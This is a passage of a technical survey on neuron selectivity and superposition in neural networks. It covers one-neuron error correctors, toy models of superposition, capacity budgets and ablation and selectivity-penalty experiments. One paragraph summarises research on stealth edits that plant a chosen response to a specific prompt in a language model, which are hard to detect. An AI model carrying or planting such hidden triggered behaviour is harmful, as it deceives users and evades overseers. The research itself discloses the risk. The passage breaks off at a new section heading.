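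Gorban, Tyukin and their collaborators have applied the same geometry to correcting a trained network's errors without retraining it, since retraining is expensive and may introduce new errors. They add a corrector, which consists of a classifier that detects the error and a rule that then changes the output. In the simplest case, the classifier is a single neuron that takes the network's internal activity as input.

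Suppose a network that looks for pedestrians has mistaken a lamp post for one. The engineer records the activity y of an internal layer for the lamp post and the activity of the same layer for many correct detections. The corrector's weights are then

w = C⁻¹(y − m)

where m is the average activity for the correct detections and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the components vary and how they vary together. This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Multiplying by the inverse of C reduces the influence of directions in which the correct detections differ widely among themselves. The threshold is the corrector's weighted sum for the lamp post. Whenever the network reports a pedestrian and the sum reaches the threshold, the corrector cancels the report. In every other case, the output stays as it was. The calculation takes one step, with no repeated passes through the data.

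In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) tested the method on VGG-11, a convolutional network they had trained on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The corrector took its input from one of the last layers, which has 4,096 units.

The experimenters first tested a simpler corrector that skips the covariance matrix. Its weight vector points from the average of the data to the error, and its threshold is as high as it can be without missing the error. In 25 trials with one error each, this neuron always caught the error, but it also rejected an average of 2.1% of the correct detections, or about 2,400 of the 114,000. If the data had been spread evenly through a 4,096-dimensional ball, it would almost certainly have rejected no correct detections. The experimenters attribute the false rejections to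 the uneven spread of the data. Two standard tests suggested that only 13 or 45 directions held most of the meaningful variation.

Fisher's discriminant solved this problem. The team reduced the data to the 50 directions with the most variation and again tried correcting 25 errors one at a time. Each corrector removed its error and kept all 114,000 correct detections. One neuron could also remove 25 errors together without rejecting any correct detection, but only when the team kept more than 87 directions, since the separation was imperfect with 50.

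The next test used a street video from Nottingham with 4,039 hand-counted images of pedestrians. The network found 2,896 of them and also reported 189 pedestrians that were not there. One neuron removed more than ten of these false detections without losing any correct ones. Correctors fitted to only a few errors also removed some they had not been fitted to, so they had learned something about the type of mistake. As the team fitted the neuron to more errors, it began to reject correct detections too.

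For two other videos, Gorban and colleagues report results for a support vector machine, which also uses a single flat cut but finds it by repeated optimisation. On a video from the research institute INRIA, it removed all 31 false detections and lost one of 490 correct ones. On a video from the university ETH Zurich, it removed all nine false detections but lost 118 of 4,288 correct ones, about 13 for every error it fixed. The team fitted a new corrector for each video, so the results are better evidence of how well one neuron can separate known errors than of how well it would handle errors in a new video.

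These correctors can only cancel detections, so they could not recover the 1,143 pedestrians that the network missed in the Nottingham video. A corrector for missed pedestrians would have to examine every image region that the network rejected, and these regions far outnumber the detections.

### Where one neuron is not enough

A single neuron handles many unrelated errors poorly, just as it does many unrelated memories, because its threshold has to fall as their number grows, so it rejects more correct cases. Gorban and Tyukin show that if the errors are similar enough, the threshold need not depend on their number. They therefore recommend sorting the errors into clusters and fitting one neuron to each cluster.

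Gorban and colleagues report a test of this approach in the 2020 review. An older face detector had processed video of streets in Montreal. Judged against a more powerful detector, 21,896 of its detections were faces and 9,372 were errors. The team fitted the correctors to a random half of the data, reduced to 200 dimensions. A corrector that treated all the errors as one cluster removed 90% of them, but also removed 5% of the faces. At those rates, the share of detections that are faces rises from 70% to about 96%. Performance improved significantly with more clusters, up to 100. Keeping more than 200 dimensions could make performance worse, because directions with hardly any variation make the calculation unstable.

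Another way to use a small group is to require two neurons to agree. The first neuron fires for the error and perhaps for a few correct cases. The second has weights perpendicular to those of the first and only needs to separate the error from those few cases. In the 2016 paper, Gorban and colleagues prove that the second neuron can almost always do this if there are fewer of those cases than dimensions. With 30 dimensions, 10 million correct cases and a first plane at 0.8 of the ball's radius, the guaranteed chance of success is about 33% with one neuron and 99.9% with two.

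They did not test this pair of neurons in the pedestrian experiments. Gorban and Tyukin later wrote that a cascade of correctors "drastically improves" performance and cited the 2016 paper, but that paper leaves the experiment to future work. These studies therefore support the use of pairs only with mathematical arguments.

Small groups of neurons can also pass corrections from one system to another. In an experiment the 2018 review describes, the teacher was a convolutional network with about 725,000 parameters, and the student was a much simpler pedestrian detector with 2,016. Whenever the student detected a pedestrian and the teacher did not, the system recorded an error. Corrective networks of 30 and 60 neurons then reduced the student's errors, including some they had not been fitted to. The teacher checked only the student's positive detections, so the student could not learn about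 pedestrians it had missed.

In a 2021 paper on one- and few-shot learning, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues used groups of correctors with a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The correctors fixed errors and added classes the network had not learned. In *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They changed a model's weights so that it gave a chosen response to one specific prompt, while its other behavior stayed largely the same. A measure of the intrinsic dimension of the model's features helped predict whether an edit would succeed. Because the edits are so selective, they are hard to detect, and the researchers warn that an attacker could use them to plant a response in a published model.

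### Fitted neurons and trained neurons

The success of correctors shows that activity in the layer they read from a trained network can have enough independent directions for one hyperplane to separate a single case from 114,000 others. The separation theorems predict this only for data that are sufficiently spread out, so the pedestrian experiments test whether the theory can apply to trained networks.

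These correctors are not evidence that the layer itself contains selective units, because they can work equally well in a layer of thoroughly polysemantic ones. A corrector combines the activity of thousands of units, so no single unit has to be selective. Suppose someone replaced the 4,096 units with 4,096 arbitrary mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. Every unit might then respond to many unrelated things, but Fisher's discriminant with the full covariance matrix would adjust its weights and separate exactly the same cases as before.

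The experiments also do not show that training would produce a neuron like the corrector. The engineers knew which detections were wrong and calculated the weights from the statistics of the whole dataset. A neuron that learns by the modified Oja rule receives no such information, and its weights turn towards the stimulus that excites it. It therefore resembles the simpler corrector, which wrongly rejected 2.1% of the correct detections. To be as selective as the Fisher corrector, it would need an earlier stage to rescale its inputs so that they vary about equally in all directions.

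## Why training gives some features their own unit and makes others share

The engineers who fitted correctors chose what each neuron should detect, but in ordinary training nobody does. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The loss doesn't measure what individual units detect, yet some units end up with one feature and others with several. Which of these happens depends on which features the task makes the network represent together, how many features the network has to represent with its units, and the random starting weights.

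### Tasks that put several items in one layer

The oldest explanation starts from the superposition catastrophe. Suppose three units, each either on or off, represent three words with the codes cat (1, 1, 0), dog (0, 1, 1) and pig (1, 0, 1). A later layer can tell the words apart if they appear one at a time. But if the units have to represent two words at once, and a unit is on whenever either word activates it, every pair produces (1, 1, 1), and a later layer cannot tell which two words are present. Giving each word its own unit removes this ambiguity. Letting each unit add the activity from both words also removes it, because the three pairs then produce (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), so overlap alone does not make one unit per word necessary.

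In 2014, Jeffrey Bowers and three colleagues tested whether networks facing this problem develop selective units. Each of their recurrent networks had 200 hidden units and saw lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven short words, from a vocabulary of 30 or 300. The network read one word per step, then had to switch on the output units for all the words in the list at once. The researchers called a unit localist if a gap of more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, separated its responses to one word or letter from its responses to all others.

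With 30 words, localist units were rare in networks that saw one word at a time and became more common as the lists grew longer. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and overlapping input codes, an average of 21 of the 30 words had their own unit. With 300 words, which outnumbered the hidden units, no unit stood for a single word, but some stood for single letters. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, while those trained on three-word lists had an average of six and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. However, the networks recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists correctly.

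A second study in 2016 trained networks to reproduce lists of one to nine words in order. Bowers (2017) reports in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* that the networks could recall lists of new words only if they had learned localist units. They learned these units with the large vocabulary, and 33 of the units responded to single letters. With the small vocabulary, the networks held several words at once but had no localist units, even though the researchers had lowered the required gap to 0.1. Deleting a letter unit reduced accuracy on words with that letter by 25% on average, so other units must also have carried information about the letter.

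Martin later repeated the 2014 task in newer software and got a different result. Networks with the original settings did not learn the task. With other settings they matched or exceeded the original accuracy, but no unit in a trained network reached the 0.5 gap, and list length made no difference even at a threshold of 0.1. In one experiment with 30 words, an average of 39 units were selective for a word, whether the networks were trained on single words or seven-word lists. LSTMs, a more powerful kind of recurrent network, recalled 98% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary but had no units selective for a word or a letter.

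The starting weights mattered more than the task. When Martin drew them from the wide range that Bowers had used, untrained networks averaged 20.5 word-selective units and trained networks averaged 22.2. The most selective unit in the study, with a gap of almost 0.5, was in an untrained network. Martin could not explain why the two studies' results differ. Together, the results suggest that co-activation can lead a network to develop selective units but does not always do so.

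These networks were also tiny, and their data were unusually regular because every "a" had the same input code. A larger hidden layer might have removed the pressure altogether. Selective units can also develop without co-activation. Bowers describes a network that learned to name faces one at a time and still developed 16 localist units among 500.

In Martin's experiments, selectivity depended more clearly on how reliably a class went with some visible pattern. Martin shuffled together eight of the ten classes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that their labels no longer matched the shapes. About 4,000 of the 6,500 hidden units were then most selective for one of the two intact classes. In another experiment, Martin marked every image of certain classes with four pixels in a fixed place. Only 12 of 30,231 units separated one class perfectly from the rest, and in all 12 cases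 it was a marked class. But average selectivity was highest when five classes had marks, not when all ten did, so reliability does not fully explain selectivity either.

### More features than units

Limited space is a more general reason for sharing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it with artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is often zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden values, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

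x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case, with two features and one hidden value. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. With weights of 1 and −1, the hidden value is 1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is. The output stage treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p² and gives a loss of 1 for each feature, so the average loss is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature perfectly and always reports the second as absent, the average loss is p. With p = 0.1, the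 average loss is 0.02 if the features share the hidden value and 0.1 if one is dropped. Sharing gives a lower loss whenever p is below one half.

Importance shifts this balance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second only 0.1, dropping the second adds 0.1p to the loss, while sharing adds 1.1p². With p = 0.2, these are 0.02 and 0.044, so the important feature should be the only one using the hidden value. With p = 0.05, they are 0.005 and 0.00275, so the two should share it.

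Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance using two hidden values. When all the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the nonlinear output never made features share, because it could not remove the interference between them.

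Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden layer as a budget. If Wᵢ is the list of weights that connect feature i to the hidden units, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Capacity is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of hidden units. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature keeps a full dimension if, even at capacity 1, a further increase would reduce the loss by more than that, and it gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less.

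They apply this to a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², by adding up the squares of its hidden units. If each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first term is the error on the features themselves, and the second comes from false interactions between features that share. The number k is the kurtosis, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. For a feature that is present with probability p and, when present, takes values spread evenly around zero, k = 1.8/p. Rare features therefore have a large k, which makes the first term dominate, so sharing reduces the loss.

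In a model with six features and three units, where five of the features have importance 1 and each feature is present 10% of the time, k is 18. By the formulas, the sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above about 2.1, shares if it is between 0.18 and 2.1, and gets nothing if it is below 0.18. If the features are present 1% of the time, the sharing range widens to 0.02 to 2.5. If they are present more than 60% of the time, k is below 3 and sharing never occurs.

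The number of features in one unit depends on the network's design. In Elhage's model, features often pair off, so a suitable choice of units would leave only two features in each. In the sum-of-squares model, the features that share units are all spread over many units at once.

### Features that occur together

In the two-feature example, the features were assumed to occur independently. If they do not, the loss from sharing is twice the probability that both are present. The table shows the consequences when each feature is present 10% of the time.

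| How the second feature occurs | Both present | Loss from sharing | Loss from dropping one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never with the first | 0% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Independently of the first | 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| With the first half of the time | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always with the first | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in training. In a network with four features and two hidden values, features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones. A larger network had ten hidden values and two groups of ten features, with the features in each group always occurring together. Features within a group were nearly perpendicular, and all the sharing was between groups. When there were too few hidden values for that, the network gave features that occurred together similar directions or merged them into one, which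 loses little if they nearly always occur together.

This fits Bowers's results well. In the 300-word vocabulary, each letter occurs in 10% of the words, and no word contains two different initial consonants. A network that sees one word at a time can therefore store two such letters in one unit without interference. In lists of seven words, each letter is present in about half of the lists, and two given initial consonants are both present in about a quarter. Sharing a unit would then often cause interference, so we would expect letter units under the capacity account. But the same reasoning predicts that list length should have mattered in Martin's networks, and it did not. The toy calculation assumes that the hidden layer is short of space and that a fixed rule reads it, and a recurrent network with 200 graded units may satisfy neither condition.

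### Why features line up with single units

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own unit, because a dimension is a direction in the space of activity and can run diagonally across several units. In a layer without a nonlinearity, nothing favors one direction over another, because rotating all the activity and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer lacks a privileged basis. Examples include word embeddings and the vectors passed between the blocks of a transformer.

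A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately usually removes this freedom. For example, a network might represent two features with two hidden units, replace negative values in each unit with zero, and reconstruct the features through the same weights. If each feature has its own unit, with weight 1, the network reconstructs both perfectly. If the weights are rotated by 45 degrees, the first feature has weights (0.71, −0.71) and the second has (0.71, 0.71). When only the first feature is present, the hidden activity would be (0.71, −0.71), but the second unit's negative value is replaced with zero. Both features are then reconstructed as 0.5, so the output doesn't show which one was present. The rotated weights therefore give a higher loss, and training favors giving each feature its own unit.

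Not every nonlinearity favors aligning features with individual units. In the sum-of-squares model, two units with values a and b contribute a² + b². The rotated values (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 contribute the same amount, so rotation does not change the loss. Even a nonlinearity that does favor alignment can sometimes lose its effect during training. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden units adjustable biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the units in the range where they behave linearly.

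Without those biases, the features did line up with units. For each level of sparsity, the researchers trained 1,000 networks with ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units, then examined the network with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is present | What the five units represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three units have one feature each, and two units share three features |
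| 15% | Two units have one feature each, and three units share five |
| 12% | One unit has one feature, and four units share six |
| 5% to 8% | All five units share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature has its own pair of units |

The last arrangement is a neat one, since five units form exactly ten pairs. The important features kept their own units longest.

In a harder test, a network with 40 hidden units had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. This takes two units per feature if no units are shared, one for positive values and one for negative. Every unit stood for one feature until the features became quite rare. When each feature was present 10% of the time, a few units were slightly mixed, and at 0.1% all of them were highly mixed. In between, many units had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The features with small weights show up only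 at lower activity, which may be one reason the examples that activate a unit most strongly make it look more selective than it is. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### How a small initial lead grows

Exchanging two hidden units does not change the loss, so the course of training, rather than the lowest possible loss, determines which unit gets which feature. If two units started with identical weights, every update would change them in the same way and they would stay identical, so networks start from random weights. Physicists have studied this process since 1995, when David Saad and Sara Solla analysed "student" networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The student's hidden units can remain almost alike for a long time before each specialises in a different part of the teacher.

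The loss in the sum-of-squares model shows how a small difference can grow. Take one unit and two equally important features (v = 1), with weights w₁ and w₂, and write n₁ and n₂ for the squares of the weights. If training follows the slope of the loss downhill in very small steps, then

dn₁/dt = 8n₁[(k − 1)(1 − n₁) − 2n₂]

dn₂/dt = 8n₂[(k − 1)(1 − n₂) − 2n₁]

Each feature's growth slows as its own weight approaches 1, and the other feature slows it further. Ecologists use equations of this form for two species that compete for the same food. Dividing each equation by its own n and subtracting gives

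d ln(n₁/n₂)/dt = 8(3 − k)(n₁ − n₂)

If k is below 3, the feature with the larger weight pulls further ahead. If k is above 3, the other one catches up.

Suppose the weights start at 0.11 and 0.10. If the features are always present and spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8. Both weights grow at first, but the second peaks at about 0.45 and then falls to zero, while the first rises to 1. The unit ends up with only the feature whose weight started 0.01 higher. The final loss is 0.8, compared with 1.14 for the best equal split. If the features are present only 10% of the time, k is 18 and both weights settle at 0.95, regardless of which started higher. The loss is then 3.6, compared with 17 if the unit dropped one feature. At exactly k = 3, the ratio between the weights stays at its starting value.

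There is some evidence that units also take on their roles early when a network has many of them. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that in a small network that learned to recognise digits, a distinct pattern of activity formed for each digit early in training and then barely changed over some 200,000 updates. These patterns involved many units, so they do not show that any single unit had specialised.

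### What sparsity penalties add

Designers can also encourage alignment by adding a penalty to the loss for every nonzero weight. Suppose one feature can use two units, and the loss without the penalty is (1 − w₁² − w₂²)². Any pair of weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1 then minimizes the loss. Training from 0.10 and 0.08 keeps their ratio and ends at 0.78 and 0.62, so the feature is spread over both units. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights changes this result. It pulls both weights down at the same rate, which reduces the smaller one by a larger fraction. The gap between them grows until the first weight is about 0.99 and the second is zero. The penalty favors alignment because a diagonal weight vector has a larger sum of absolute weights than an aligned one of the same length. For vectors of length 1, the sum is 1.41 at 45 degrees and 1 when aligned.

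A penalty on activity can instead make features that often occur together share a unit, because one active unit incurs a smaller penalty than two. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds that in sparse autoencoders, which have to reconstruct their input with few active units, mixed units arise when two features are frequently present together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present half of the time have a correlation of zero but occur together in a quarter of all inputs. In Elhage's model, which has no such penalty, features that often occurred together were represented separately as long as there was room. Sparsity in the data and sparsity imposed by a penalty can therefore have different effects on whether the same two features share a unit.

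### Units that are mixed by accident

Units can also be mixed when there are more than enough units for each feature to have its own. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues showing that starting weights can cause this by placing a neuron close to several concepts at once. Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 units, and each feature ends up in the unit whose random starting weight for it is largest. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the same unit, so about five pairs will share a unit on average. The chance that no features share is only 0.6%.

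In about half of these pairs, the two starting weights have opposite signs. As in the example of two features in one hidden value, such a pair causes error only when both features are present. If the features rarely occur together, separating them would hardly reduce the loss, so the unit is likely to stay mixed.

Adding units would reduce accidental sharing less than sharing caused by a lack of space. Sharing for lack of space could end once there is a unit for every feature, whereas the number of accidental pairs in this calculation only halves each time the number of units doubles. The two causes should also produce different patterns across networks. Accidents would combine different features each time training starts from new random weights, so a mixed unit would seldom have a counterpart in another network. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers could use this difference to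 detect mixed units, but that the method would fail if the data determine which features share, since the same combinations would then recur.

Some units in language models may only appear to be mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that the seemingly unrelated inputs a unit responds to may share a word. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money might have a single feature, the word itself, in which case neither crowding nor chance is needed to explain it.

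## Whether networks need class-selective units, and when in training

A unit can become selective for a feature for several reasons, including accidents of the starting weights, so a network does not necessarily depend on its selective units. Researchers have tested whether networks need these units by removing them from trained networks and by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. Nearly all of these experiments use image classifiers, and most measure selectivity with the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's average response to the class it responds to most strongly with its average response to all other images.

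### Removing one unit at a time

Researchers ablate a unit by fixing its output at a constant value, usually zero, and then measure how much worse the network performs. If a network depends mainly on its selective units, ablating them should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ResNets are deep convolutional networks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output.

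A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The team repeated the test with mutual information, which also detects units that carry information about several classes, and got similar results.

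Other experiments led Morcos and colleagues to suspect that selective units might even be harmful. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the team removed more units at random, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did worst on new images were also more sensitive to removals than the five that did best. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activity during training, made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective.

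These results link good generalisation to a low reliance on single units, but a unit that the network relies on need not be class-selective. The near-zero correlation in the digit network suggests that a unit's selectivity is largely unrelated to how much the network relies on it. Batch normalisation also changes many other aspects of training, so its benefits need not come from lower selectivity.

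### Damage to single classes

Removing a single unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single channels from versions of AlexNet and a ResNet trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. One channel in the last convolutional layer of the Places-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

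The two results are consistent. A combined loss of 38 points across two of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by 38/365, or about 0.1 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the overall loss.

For more than half of the channels in the bed channel's layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Yet removing any single channel in the network's convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Selecting the worst-hit of 365 classes after the removal exaggerates the damage somewhat, but each class had 200 test images, so a 10-point loss means 20 more errors, too many to dismiss as noise.

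Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy. Removing them also did more damage to the worst-hit class. For each class, they then removed the channels whose loss hurt that class most, one after another. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random channels had a negligible effect.

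These experiments show that some selective units matter, but the relevant selectivity may be for features rather than classes. Beds help the network recognise several of the 365 categories but are not a category themselves. Similarly, a channel for wheels in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet mattered most for classes in which wheels are an important part. In 2018, Jumpei Ukita studied selectivity for edge orientation, which has no direct connection with class labels, and found that removing highly orientation-selective units from early layers did more damage than removing unselective ones.

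### Redundancy

A unit can also seem unimportant because other units do the same job. Suppose five identical units each add 1 to the evidence for "dog", and the network outputs "dog" whenever the total is at least 3. Removing any one unit leaves a total of 4 and doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. But removing three leaves a total of 2, and the network misses every dog.

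A unit with no class selectivity can still be necessary if it carries information only in combination with another unit. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, give the example of two on-off units that indicate one class when exactly one of them is on and another class otherwise. Each unit can be on half of the time for each class, so its selectivity is zero, but without either one the network can only guess.

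Amjad and colleagues therefore removed units cumulatively, in order of how informative each was about the class. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 networks of each kind. The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network had 500 units. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing two units together in that study often did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as redundancy would predict.

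Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together and found, much as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing the units least informative about the class did more damage than removing units at random. When they ranked the units within each layer separately, the more informative or selective units generally mattered more.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose three units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing each one alone lowers accuracy by 3, 4 and 5 points, respectively. Three units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 0, 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing a more selective unit lowers accuracy more. Across all six units, however, the correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is −0.69, because the later units are more selective and removing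 them does less damage. In the real networks, early units extracted general features that all later layers depended on, while later units were more class-specific and more redundant.

This explains only part of the original result. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlations layer by layer on CIFAR-10, and found negative correlations within the early layers and none in the later ones, whereas the paradox would require positive ones. Differences between the networks may explain the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found a weaker relation in their own networks when they used it, or when they replaced the usual nonlinearity with a smooth, S-shaped one.

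### Removing neurons from language models

The early evidence from language models is also mixed. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTM networks that translated between languages or predicted the next word. To find neurons for a linguistic property, such as being a verb, they trained a simple classifier to predict the property from all the neurons and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. To find neurons that matter to the model, they trained three models on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model.

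The second ranking identified very important neurons. Removing the top 50, or 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5 points. But these neurons were important because of something that independently trained models shared, which need not be selectivity. Several of them tracked a word's position in its sentence, with strongly negative values at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end, so they were active for most words.

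The ranking by linguistic property is closer to a test of selectivity. Removing its top neurons did less damage than removing the top neurons of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing the bottom ones. Some properties were spread across more neurons than others. The names of the months relied on just a couple of neurons, and nouns on several dozen.

Dalvi and colleagues also found that many neurons carried the same information. In the English-to-French translation model, a classifier that used all the neurons identified parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. When they retrained it on only the top tenth of the neurons, it reached 89.1%, and on only the bottom tenth it reached 80.6%. However, assigning each word its most common part of speech was right 91.6% of the time, so much of this accuracy may come from neurons that identify words rather than grammar.

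### Training networks with less selectivity

Ablation has a limit that has nothing to do with redundancy. It removes a unit from a network whose other weights have adapted to that unit's presence, so it cannot show whether the network could have learned the task without selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective to

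loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The second term averages the selectivity index over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers do not dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. If α is negative, selective units increase the loss, so training makes units less selective, and a positive α has the opposite effect.

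They trained 20 networks for each setting. They used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Normal mean index | Reduced mean index | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
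| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

ResNet18 was most accurate with less selectivity than it normally learns, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. ResNet20 could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and nearly all of it with a drop of about two percentage points. An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about 2.1 times as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the rest, and an index of 0.01 means a ratio of 1.02. A network can therefore classify well even when its hidden channels, on average, respond barely more strongly to one class than to the others.

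Raising selectivity harmed all three networks, even at the weakest setting Leavitt and Morcos tried. With α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. One possible reason is that a channel devoted to one class is of little use in recognizing the others. The layers in ResNet18's first block have 64 channels each, too few to give each of the 200 classes its own. But a shortage of channels cannot fully explain the harm, because ResNet20 had only ten classes to learn and its accuracy fell even faster.

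Leavitt and Morcos considered other causes of the harm. In ResNet20, a positive α made some units fall permanently silent, which reduces the network's capacity. Accuracy still collapsed when they used a nonlinearity that prevents this. They also considered whether units had reached a high selectivity index by responding to almost no images. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, most units were still active for over 80% of the images.

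The effects differed between early and late layers. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Reducing it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. This fits the ablation results, in which later layers had more class-specific units.

### Whether selectivity had only moved

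A network could satisfy the penalty without really losing its selectivity. It could replace a unit for dogs and a unit for cars with two mixtures of them, from which a later layer could recover the originals by adding and subtracting. It could also add a constant to every response. If a unit's response is 2 to one class and 1 to the rest, its index is 0.33. Adding 8 to both responses lowers the index to 0.05, although the difference between them is still 1.

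Leavitt and Morcos therefore compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in two networks whose activity matches best. The method ignores rotations, rescalings and added constants, so if selectivity had only been hidden by one of these changes, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one about as closely as it resembles another penalised one. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest one for ResNet18, and stronger penalties led to larger differences.

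That comparison shows that the representation changed, but not that it became less selective. To test this, they searched each layer for the perpendicular directions with the highest possible selectivity, after shifting the activity along each direction so that its lowest value was zero. The selectivity they could recover was always higher than that of single units, but it fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had also reduced selectivity in combinations of units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed, presumably because the output layer needs directions that separate the classes.

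In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos concluded that the class selectivity of single neurons may mislead researchers trying to understand how a network functions. Their results support this for accuracy on ordinary test images, but in a follow-up experiment they found that selectivity can affect robustness. Networks with more selective units were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, while networks with less selective units were more robust to natural distortions.

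### A rise and fall in the first epochs

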